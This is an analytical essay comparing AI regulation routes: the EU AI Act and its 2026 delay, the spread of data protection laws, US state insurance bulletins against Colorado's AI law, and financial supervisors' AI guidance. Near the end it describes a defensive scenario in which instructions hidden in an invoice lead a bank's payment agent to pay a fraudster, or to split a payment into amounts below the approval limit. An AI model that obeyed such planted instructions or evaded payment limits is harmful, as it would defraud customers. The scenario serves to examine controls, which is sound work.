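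The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the member governments added one. Developers have to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. If training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, the law presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer also has to test it for such risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

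### How the timetable slipped

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates changed as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
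| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay began with technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard counts as complying with the matching part of the Act, so companies and authorities were waiting for the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the law.

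The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead and reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have started.

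The omnibus also changed some of the duties. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to support their staff's learning, with no particular level to reach. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, therefore isn't quite right to say that nothing already in force was rolled back. AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to cover it by August 2028.

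Some critics wanted bigger changes. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". There was a decent case for a delay, because without standards companies can't be sure they comply and inspectors have no agreed criteria to check them against. But the duties now start in December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards exist, so the same problem could come back.

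A less noticed clause may matter more to banks. It exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin, as long as their design does not change significantly. This gives a bank a reason to launch a new credit model in November 2027 rather than January 2028. But banks recalibrate such models regularly, and they would lose the exemption if recalibration counted as a significant change.

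For credit scoring, the time from proposal to application will be six years and eight months. Singapore's supervisor published its draft guidelines four and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and its first deadline for financial firms falls two months before the EU's. (Singapore's controls for individual AI systems, the closer equivalent, follow in October 2028.)

### Why statutes take longer

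A bank supervisor mainly has to deal with banks, whereas a general AI law affects police forces, hospitals, employers, artists and software companies, most of which have a ministry or a lobby to speak for them. Brazil's bill was still in the lower house in November 2026, two years after the Senate passed it. It would make AI developers pay copyright owners, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), so publishers and musicians have a stake in it. In June a lower-house committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights, which covers human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

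Unlike supervisors' drafts, bills also lapse when a legislature's term or session ends. South Korea's earlier AI bills lapsed when parliament's term ended in May 2024, and legislators had to start again. Canada's AI bill was part of a larger package on privacy, which lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025.

Constitutions also set limits. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to keep its single market working, and national security stays with the member states, so the Act leaves out military AI. In Brazil, only the president can propose a law that reorganises federal agencies, but a senator proposed the AI bill, so opponents could challenge the parts that give agencies new powers.

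Legislatures can still be quick. Japan's passed its AI law in three months, but the law contained little for companies to oppose. Vietnam's passed a law with binding duties in about two months, but its National Assembly rarely refuses government requests. Vietnam then gave AI systems already in use in finance until September 2027 to comply. Legislatures have been slow where a law would bind powerful companies and someone could block it.

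### What a statute can do that guidance cannot

Statutes can give people rights they can enforce in court. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. She went to court under EU data protection law, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the rating worked. From December 2027, the AI Act will give people a similar right when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. Under Singapore's FEAT principles, firms should also explain decisions, but the principles are voluntary, so customers cannot sue to enforce them.

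A statute can also set fines in advance. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €700 million. The maximum for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. American bank supervisors, by contrast, have said they won't criticise a bank for ignoring their model risk guidance.

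The third difference is that OSFI makes Canadian firms responsible for getting documentation from their vendors, while the AI Act puts part of that duty on the vendor. The seller of a high-risk system has to supply instructions that let the buyer understand and supervise it, and the developer of a general-purpose model has to inform companies that build on it. This helps small firms most, because they have the least power to negotiate.

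### Data protection law as a longer record

General AI laws are too new to show much about how such laws spread or whether anyone enforces them. Data protection law has a record of more than 50 years and works in a similar way, with rules that apply to almost every sector, rights for individuals and usually an authority to enforce them. Greenleaf and Cottier, in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, counted the countries that adopted their first such law in each decade:

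| Decade | New countries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 10 |
| 1980s | 10 | 20 |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 |
| 2010s | 62 | 142 |

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* counts differently and finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. If between 200 and 240 countries and territories could adopt such a law, adoption reached half of them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, so reaching half took at least 40 years, and only insider trading bans took longer.

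The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced its earlier data protection rules and has applied since May 2018, did not cause a rush of countries to adopt their first data protection law. About six countries a year did so in the 2010s, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020. Because fewer countries still lacked a law by then, the share of them adopting one each year rose from about 5% to between 6% and 7%, assuming a total of 240 countries. Cheaper internet access or a few well-publicised data leaks could explain this modest increase as well as the GDPR does.

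The GDPR had a clearer effect on what the laws contain. In 2019 and 2020 at least 13 countries updated or replaced existing laws, and the GDPR almost always influenced the result (Greenleaf, *Global data privacy laws 2021*). It also substantially influenced most of the 12 first-time laws that followed by March 2022 (Greenleaf, *Now 157 Countries*). Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concluded, for the first time in a series that began in 2011, that revisions of old laws had become more important than new ones. Counts of adopters miss this kind of spread because a country that rewrites its law to match the GDPR was already counted.

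### Enforcement outside Europe

African data protection laws look strong as written. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) read the laws of 20 countries for *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*. All 20 provide for a data protection authority, financial penalties and criminal penalties, and 65% let individuals sue.

Data protection authorities are often weak. In late 2021 a project brought together regulators from 11 countries in Africa and Latin America, and Internews' *Understanding the Challenges Data* (2022) describes small budgets, "skeleton staff" and offices that depend on the ministries they are supposed to oversee. Future of Privacy Forum's *African DPAs Strategies Report* (2022) notes that earlier research focused on how countries passed their laws, so little was known about what the authorities did afterwards. Research on Basel II likewise covers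 adoption better than what supervisors did afterwards.

Enforcement has picked up since then. Kenya fined the phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings (about $40,000) in 2022, and Angola fined a mobile operator $150,000 in 2023. Uganda won its first criminal conviction in July 2025, against a director of a digital lender, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). The article also reports that 45 African countries now have laws and 39 have working authorities. These two counts come from a cryptocurrency payments company, so they may not be exact.

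The largest penalty by far is the $220 million that Nigeria's consumer protection agency imposed on Meta in 2024. Raji and colleagues note that the other African fines average less than $1 million. The Meta penalty was for breaches of consumer law as well as data law, so it is better evidence of a determined consumer agency than of an effective data protection law.

Most data protection authorities worldwide impose fines or other penalties, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024). The survey covers only assembly members that chose to answer, so it probably leaves out many inactive authorities. Still, data protection has reached the enforcement step of the ladder in a good number of countries outside Europe. Some took many years to get there, and there is much less evidence on whether companies in these countries handle data more carefully.

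### Whether the EU's market spreads its rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide influence of EU law the "Brussels effect" and attributes it mainly to the size of the EU's market, which few large companies can do without. If the EU has the strictest rules and it costs more to make two versions of a product than one, companies will sell the EU version everywhere. They then have a reason to want the same rules at home, so that their local competitors have to follow them too. In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this argument to the draft AI Act and tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread both through companies and through other countries' laws.

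There is some evidence that the EU's approach to AI rules has had influence outside the EU. South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil have laws or bills that put heavier duties on riskier systems, as the EU had proposed in 2021. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A developer normally trains a model once for the whole world, so tests it runs for the EU also benefit users elsewhere.

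There is also evidence against this. Japan and Taiwan passed laws without duties for companies, and Canada's bill lapsed. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld a new model from the EU because of uncertainty about EU rules. Companies can therefore leave the European market or sell it a different product. South Korea's law applies extra safety duties to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. That threshold is ten times the EU's but the same as in a 2023 US executive order, so South Korea seems to have borrowed from more than one place.

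Shared vocabulary proves little, as with financial guidance. IRSG's *AI in financial services* (2026) says that most jurisdictions draw on the same general principles from the OECD, the G20 and the G7 but carry them out very differently. The IRSG represents the British financial industry and argues against new global rules, so it has an interest in saying that principles are enough, but its description fits the table of laws above.

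The GDPR also gives governments an incentive to copy it that the AI Act lacks. Companies can send personal data from the EU freely to a country if the Commission has found that country's law adequate. Under the AI Act, a Brazilian or Canadian company gets the same treatment in Europe whether or not its home country has an AI law. The GDPR's incentive is easy to overrate, though, because fewer than 20 countries and territories have an adequacy decision, and most of the governments that copied the EU's rules are not among them. Some also have competing commitments. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (Greenleaf, 2019) points out that a Pacific trade agreement that took effect in 2018 restricts how far its members can limit data exports, and that at least three of them may already have made contrary promises.

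The market-size argument is weakest for the AI that banks use. A credit model trained on German borrowers is of little use in Kenya, so a bank operating in both countries needs two models and saves nothing by applying the EU's rules to the Kenyan one. If EU law changes AI products elsewhere, it will probably do so through general-purpose models, whose developers already have to comply. The EU's high-risk duties cannot have had much effect on companies yet. South Korea began applying its own version almost two years before the EU's start date, so any rules it copied from the EU were untested.

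### Where the AI Act meets financial supervision

Annex III lists two financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It leaves out fraud detection, loans to companies, and car and home insurance. EIOPA's 2025 opinion covers insurers' other AI systems and leaves the high-risk ones to the Act.

William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a whole system as high-risk if any of its functions is high-risk. If a bank used one AI assistant to answer customers' questions and assess their loan applications, the whole assistant would be high-risk. Banks will probably respond by keeping credit assessment in a separate system, which would also be easier to inspect.

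The Act normally makes a country's financial supervisor responsible for enforcing these duties when a bank or insurer uses such a system for its financial services. A country can choose another authority if that authority coordinates with the supervisor. The omnibus kept this arrangement. It gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but leaves some exceptions, including financial institutions, to national authorities, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

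Banks' existing inspectors will therefore enforce the general law. Banks can also meet some of its duties, including parts of quality management and record-keeping, by following existing rules on bank governance. Nobody has to set up a new authority for banks, which avoids one of the problems that delayed the Act elsewhere.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, compared the Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing EU banking and payments law. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* reports that the EBA found no structural conflict but rated only one pair of provisions "fully aligned". That pair covers the consumer's right to an explanation, which is also in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. The EBA rated most of the other pairs "partially aligned" or "complementary". It left roughly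 a third unrated because there was no comparable provision.

Those scores are only a rough measure of how much the Act adds, because they give a minor record-keeping rule the same weight as a duty to test for bias. Partial alignment can also hide a difference in purpose, since bank rules on models mainly protect the bank and the AI Act mainly protects the applicant. A model that wrongly rejects 500 good borrowers costs the bank some profit but poses little threat to its solvency. A supervisor applying only bank rules might reasonably consider that a minor problem.

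## State insurance supervisors and state legislatures in the United States

The American states offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between sectoral rules and general AI laws. States have been able to adopt a ready-made AI text for insurers since December 2023 and to copy Colorado's general AI law since May 2024. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the insurance text. No other state had a law like Colorado's in force, and Colorado repealed its own that month before it took effect.

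### What the bulletin asks of insurers

The insurance text comes from the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, which cannot compel its members. In 2025, an industry representative asked whether states would have to take part in a trial of new examination questions, and a commissioner replied that the association had no authority to bind them, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025).

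The NAIC chose a model bulletin for AI, which a commissioner can issue alone, over a model law. A bulletin sets out how the commissioner reads existing law and what examiners may ask insurers to show them, but it creates no new duties. Maryland's commissioner reminded colleagues that the text was only "interpretive" when the NAIC adopted it on 4 December 2023, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* reports.

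The bulletin is based on five older model laws, which among other things forbid unfair handling of claims and unfairly discriminatory prices. Suppose an insurer buys a model that prices home insurance from aerial photographs of roofs. Under the NAIC (2023) text, the insurer should cover the model in a written AI programme, for which senior managers answer to the board. It should check the vendor and, "where appropriate and available", get contract terms that allow it to audit the vendor and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. It should also test the model, tell customers that it uses AI, and keep the documents an examiner may request, such as a list of its models, test results and vendor contracts.

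The bulletin lets insurers show that they comply with the law in other ways, and its stated goal is "not to prescribe specific practices". Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, suggest adding measurable benchmarks, such as how often to test a model and which error rates to record.

### Who adopted it

Alaska was first, on 1 February 2024. The table uses the dates in the latest adoption list from the NAIC (2026), which runs to 1 May 2026:

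| Time since December 2023 | Adoptions | Share of the 50 states and DC | Share of all 56 NAIC members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 | 37% | 34% |
| 24 months | 24 | 47% | 43% |
| 29 months (latest list) | 25 | 49% | 45% |
| 36 months | At least 25 | At least 49% | At least 45% |

The last row assumes that no state has withdrawn its bulletin since May. Thirteen of the adoptions came in the first half of 2024. Cole and colleagues count 15, apparently because they date the Delaware and New Jersey adoptions a year too early.

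The bulletin spread very quickly for a year and then almost stopped, just short of half of the NAIC's members. None of the four most populous states has adopted it. California, Texas and New York have their own guidance, and Florida has none on the list. Large insurance departments have the resources to write their own text, while small ones save work by using the NAIC's. Including states with their own insurance rules brings the total to 29, and this broader count reached exactly half of the members in March 2025. But the rules in California, Texas and Colorado are older than the bulletin, so they can't be evidence that it spread.

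Most states that adopted the NAIC model bulletin made immaterial changes or none, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*. Connecticut made one of the more useful additions, requiring a yearly certificate from insurers based in the state.

Colorado's own rule is much stricter. Since November 2023, life insurers there have had to find out whether their models or outside consumer data lead to unfair racial discrimination, and to correct it if they do. In October 2025 the state extended the rule to car and health insurers. In a July 2024 circular letter, New York also asked insurers to test for discrimination, using Colorado's term for outside data, "external consumer data and information sources". The term is distinctive enough to suggest that New York borrowed from Colorado.

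### Colorado's general law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on 17 May 2024. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those using them had to assess the systems' impact every year.

Colorado delayed the start date of its AI law from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. A replacement bill appeared on 1 May, cleared both chambers by 9 May and became law on 14 May, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. The new law, passed less than two months before the old duties were due to start, is weaker than the one it replaced.

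Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI rules. The EU reached that agreement on 7 May, when the Colorado bill was already before the legislature, so it can't have prompted the bill. The European Commission's earlier proposal for a delay could have. If it did, this would be another case of authorities following each other towards looser rules.

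The replacement drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. What remains is mostly disclosure, including a requirement that companies say when they use automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against the applicant, the company has 30 days to explain it and must offer a way to request human review, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese news site. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix most violations before facing enforcement.

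The law still gives rejected applicants meaningful rights, but it has lost most of its value as a safety measure because it no longer requires companies to check a system for discrimination before using it.

The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was on hold in October because of xAI's lawsuit. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to prepare.

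### The same states on both routes

Colorado was not the only state where the insurance supervisor finished and the legislature struggled:

| State | Insurance supervisor | General AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Own rule since November 2023, extended in October 2025 | Passed in May 2024, replaced in May 2026 before it applied |
| Connecticut | Bulletin in February 2024 | Broad bills failed in 2024 and 2025; a later act has applied since October 2026 |
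| Virginia | Bulletin in July 2024 | Legislature passed a bill; governor vetoed it in March 2025 |
| Texas | Own bulletin in September 2020 | Narrower act passed in June 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| California | Own bulletin in June 2022 | Bill on automated decisions failed in 2024 |

The first version of the Texas bill resembled Colorado's act. The version that passed bans a short list of uses, such as AI meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate illegally. The discrimination ban requires intent, so a company whose AI discriminates through carelessness does not violate it.

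California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law, but they are regulations under California's existing privacy law, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. An agency used its powers under that older statute to complete rules that the legislature had not completed.

Legislatures have been quicker to pass safety laws for developers of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws between September 2025 and September 2026, and the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit. These laws passed even though the developers are among the most powerful companies in the world, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why Colorado's approach failed to spread. Colorado's act would have affected almost every large employer, lender and landlord in the state, whereas a frontier law affects a handful of firms.

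### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can't cancel a state law. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws while Congress had stalled.

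Two drafts in Congress followed. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their draft concerns laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would probably not affect rules on how insurers use AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). There is no sign that Congress has passed either.

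Insurance supervisors have some protection from federal preemption that legislatures lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't normally displace state insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still override the supervisors' bulletins with such a law.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Much of the gap between the sectoral route's twenty-five adoptions and the one repealed law exists because a commissioner can adopt a bulletin by signing it, while a law needs a legislature's vote. The NAIC's data security model law better shows how much the vote matters, since it involved the same commissioners and insurers but needed legislation. Eleven states had passed it after three years, fewer than half as many as adopted the AI bulletin in less time.

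But the data security law also created new duties, while the AI bulletin mostly restates old ones. Insurers seem to care about this difference. They have tolerated the bulletin, but in 2025 their representatives were "united" in telling the NAIC that it did not need an AI model law. The commissioners had not decided by then whether to write one.

A fairer comparison would count only texts that require firms to look for discrimination and address it. Among insurance supervisors, only Colorado's and New York's texts qualify, and Colorado's commissioner was acting under a 2021 statute. Among legislatures, only Colorado's 2024 act qualifies, and it never applied. The sectoral route still leads, but by two to none instead of 25 to none, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Supervisors quickly adopted a text that required little of firms, and most have not tried anything more demanding.

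The two routes also overlapped more than the table shows. Colorado's 2024 act treated insurers covered by the state's insurance rule as complying, and the Texas act exempts insurers from its discrimination ban if insurance law already covers them. Legislators evidently trusted the commissioners to regulate insurers. This removed one source of opposition to the general law, but it wasn't enough in Colorado.

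### What examiners do with the bulletin

In March 2026 twelve states began testing a set of examination questions about AI, which the NAIC now calls the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Some states added it to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire.

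The August draft from the NAIC (2026) has four parts. An examiner can first ask how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what. If the answers raise concerns, the examiner can go on to the written AI programme, the high-risk models and the data behind them. For the roof model above, the insurer would have to say who built it, what its limits are, how the insurer validated it, when the insurer last tested it and whether any authority has taken action over it.

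Answers to such questions are much easier to check than compliance with a general request for good governance. But insurers set the criteria for which models are high-risk, and examiners may let them choose the size threshold for reporting. An insurer that wants fewer questions therefore has a reason to rate its models as safe, much as German banks did with their loans. The draft states that its questions about AI programmes create no new requirements.

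Four of the twelve pilot states have not adopted the bulletin. California and Colorado have their own rules, while the NAIC's list shows nothing for Florida and Louisiana. All four can still examine insurers' AI because their powers come from insurance law, not the bulletin. A count of adoptions therefore misses some supervision and includes states that may have done nothing beyond issuing the bulletin.

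The pilot was due to run through September, and the NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting. The states have not published findings about individual insurers, and answers to the questions are confidential. The best public clue to what insurers have done comes from Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best, who spoke to the NAIC's working group in August 2026. He said that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop. They told him this mostly in conversation, and he had not seen much documentation. AM Best doesn't collect such documents systematically, so many insurers may have them. Still, his account isn't encouraging, because the commissioners had asked for a written programme more than two and a half years earlier.

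Vendor contracts are another weak point. Cole and colleagues report that in a 2025 NAIC survey of 93 health insurers, about 12% said they used data or models from outside vendors under contracts that limit what regulators can see. The bulletin asks insurers to seek better terms only where these are available, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can refuse.

In May 2025 a law firm's review on Mondaq found no significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin, and no public case since then appears to rest on it. Customers have instead sued under older laws. Black homeowners sued State Farm, alleging that its claims software treated them worse than white customers, and patients sued Cigna over an algorithm that allegedly rejected claims without a doctor's review. The bulletin only interprets existing law, so a commissioner would also have to base a penalty on an older statute,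 which might make the bulletin's influence hard to see.

Most states that adopted the bulletin are still on the first step of the ladder, and the pilot has brought some of them to the start of the second. Connecticut may go further. On 4 December 2026, three years after the NAIC adopted the bulletin, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a proposal that would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI. An examiner could ask an insurer to demonstrate that it can do this.

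## What the AI guidance obliges a firm to do

The AI texts that the FSB, the OCC and Singapore's MAS issued in autumn 2026 include safeguards similar to those in Connecticut's proposal, and the FSB's are often more detailed. But a firm doesn't break the law merely by ignoring one of these texts, and only MAS tells firms directly what they should do.

### How binding each text is

The verbs in each text give a fair idea of how binding it is. MAS writes that firms "should" do something, while the OCC mostly writes that a bank "may" do it. The FSB prefers the present tense, as in firms "track and document their AI use", which reads like a description of a well-run firm.

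In its June draft, the FSB called its practices a "menu" rather than an international standard, and firms that follow them must still obey local law. The FSB did not write them for frontier model risks, although Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* says the draft came amid concern about advanced AI and cyber security, prompted partly by Anthropic's Mythos.

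The OCC says that its framework sets no expectations for banks. It calls the framework's considerations "illustrative" and doesn't ask for a separate AI risk category. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to use the framework to assess their own AI. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank for departing from it, but could still treat poor control of an AI agent as an unsafe practice. For this reason, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) treats the framework as a preview of what examiners may consider.

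Firms have more reason to follow Singapore's guidelines. A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS can consider how well the firm has followed them when it assesses how risky the firm is. A firm that MAS considers risky can expect closer supervision.

### Four questions for each provision

Four questions help to judge how much a provision requires of a firm on safety. Does it name an action or a limit? Does it call for evidence? Could a supervisor check compliance? Does the firm face any consequence if it doesn't comply?

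The table applies these questions to four safeguards from each text, covering records, testing or monitoring, limits on what AI can do, and control over a system that goes wrong. "Yes" means the authority states the point explicitly or it follows directly from the wording. "Partly" means a firm or an examiner has to fill in something important.

The FSB rows use the June draft. The final version has the same twelve practices, with some additions. The Singapore rows use the control areas that MAS announced with its November 2025 draft. The guidelines themselves are more detailed and might score higher.

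| Text | Provision | Action or limit | Evidence | Checkable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Record each AI use, its limits, who is responsible and test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FSB | Try to make AI agents misbehave ("red-teaming") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| FSB | Require human approval for an agent's larger payments and keep an audit trail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FSB | Have a "kill switch" to halt or constrain a system | Yes | No | Yes | No |
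| OCC | Document what an agent may do and when to suspend it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OCC | Monitor average performance and rare, harmful events | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| OCC | Match human involvement to the possible consequences | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| OCC | Document and test how to contain and suspend a failing system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MAS | Keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
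| MAS | Evaluate and test AI in proportion to its risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MAS | Arrange human oversight in proportion to risk | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| MAS | Monitor AI systems and manage changes to them | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Seven of the twelve provisions get a full "yes" for naming an action or limit, seven for evidence and seven for being checkable, but none gets one for consequences. The "partly" entries in the last column mark weak consequences. The FSB says that poor test results can mean a system needs updating, redeveloping or retiring, the OCC mentions escalation, and MAS can take a firm's record into account. None of these provisions requires a bank to switch off an agent that fails a test.

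The FSB's provisions earn 11 of a possible 16 full marks, the OCC's 7 and Singapore's 3, although the FSB is the only one of the three with no power over firms. Singapore scores lower partly because its rows are summaries. But it is also easier to be specific when nobody has to comply, so the FSB can list a kill switch without having to answer banks' questions about what counts as one.

The sample probably makes all three texts look more specific than they are, because it leaves out their vaguer parts. For example, the FSB's first practice is that the board aligns AI with the firm's strategy and risk appetite. Almost any board could produce minutes showing that it has done so.

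A provision can also be easy to check without being demanding. The FSB suggests human approval for an agent's transactions "above a certain value" but lets the bank choose the value. If the bank chose €10 million, an examiner could confirm that the limit works, but it would protect almost no customers.

### An AI agent that starts payments

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay customers' bills. A customer forwards a plumber's invoice, and the agent reads the account number from it and starts the payment. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice for the agent to pay a different account. The agent could also pay €4,500 instead of €450 by mistake.

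| | FSB | OCC | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Try to push the agent outside its limits; test how it interacts with other agents | Test how the bank would detect, contain and suspend a failing agent | Evaluate and test in proportion to risk |
| Restrict | Human approval for large payments; no direct access to the payment system; minimum permissions | Define which actions, data and systems the agent may use; match human approval to consequences | Human oversight in proportion to risk |
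| Record | The agent's identity, payments, main steps and use of data and tools | Purpose, permissions and circumstances that call for review or suspension | An inventory entry and a risk rating |
| Stop | Kill switch, from full shutdown to a gradual return to human operation | Suspension, fallback and recovery | No stop mechanism singled out in the announced control areas |
| Left to the bank | Which practices to use, and the payment limit | Whether to do any of this, and how strictly | The design and strength of each control |

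The FSB, which comes closest to addressing the details of this case, separates how much an AI use matters to the firm from how much harm it could do. A trial with 200 customers hardly matters to a large bank, but it is still high-risk because the agent can move money and see account data. The bank should rate the risk before and after applying its controls, and repeat the rating after an incident or when the agent moves into a critical part of the business.

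The bank could then require two people to approve any payment above, say, €10,000, and have a person send payments instead of the agent. It could also check whether the agent looks up customers whose bills it isn't paying, which might be a sign that somebody has manipulated it. Some banks already go further and "certify" agents, reviewing each one and approving it for use within defined limits.

These controls still leave gaps. A fraudster could manipulate an agent into splitting a €50,000 payment into ten payments of €5,000, each under the approval limit. A limit on the daily total would catch this, but the FSB's list of payment controls does not include one, so a sensible bank would have to identify the need and add it itself.

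Under the OCC's framework, a bank may write down before launch what the agent is for, who can give it instructions and what it is allowed to do. The agent's risk rating could take into account whether its mistakes can be reversed. Payments often can't be, so a payment agent should be rated high-risk. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare events as well as average performance. An agent that makes a million payments a month and gets 99.99% of them right still gets 100 wrong each month.

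In Singapore, the bank would list the agent in its inventory and rate it by its impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. It would then choose controls to match the rating. MAS expects these controls to be in place by October 2028, and that date is the main thing in its guidelines that the other two texts lack.

Under all three texts, the bank decides how many wrong payments are too many, how quickly somebody must be able to stop the agent, and who that person is. None of the texts requires a supervisor to approve the agent before launch, although supervisors do have to approve a bank's own capital models. A bank that adopted everything on the FSB's list would be reasonably well protected, but another could choose much weaker controls and still claim to have considered the same guidance.

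### Whose risks the guidance covers

The guidance focuses mostly on losses to the firm. The FSB measures how much an AI use matters by its importance to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties. Boards, risk managers and auditors already work with these categories, so they are a natural choice for supervisors.

The texts cover harm to customers less evenly. The FSB suggests testing for bias, letting customers appeal against decisions and telling them when AI may materially influence a decision that affects them, though it says firms don't have to disclose their use of AI in every case. MAS names fairness as one of its control areas. The OCC relies mainly on existing law, and Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If the agent pays a fraudster, payment law rather than the AI guidance determines whether the customer or the bank bears the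 loss.

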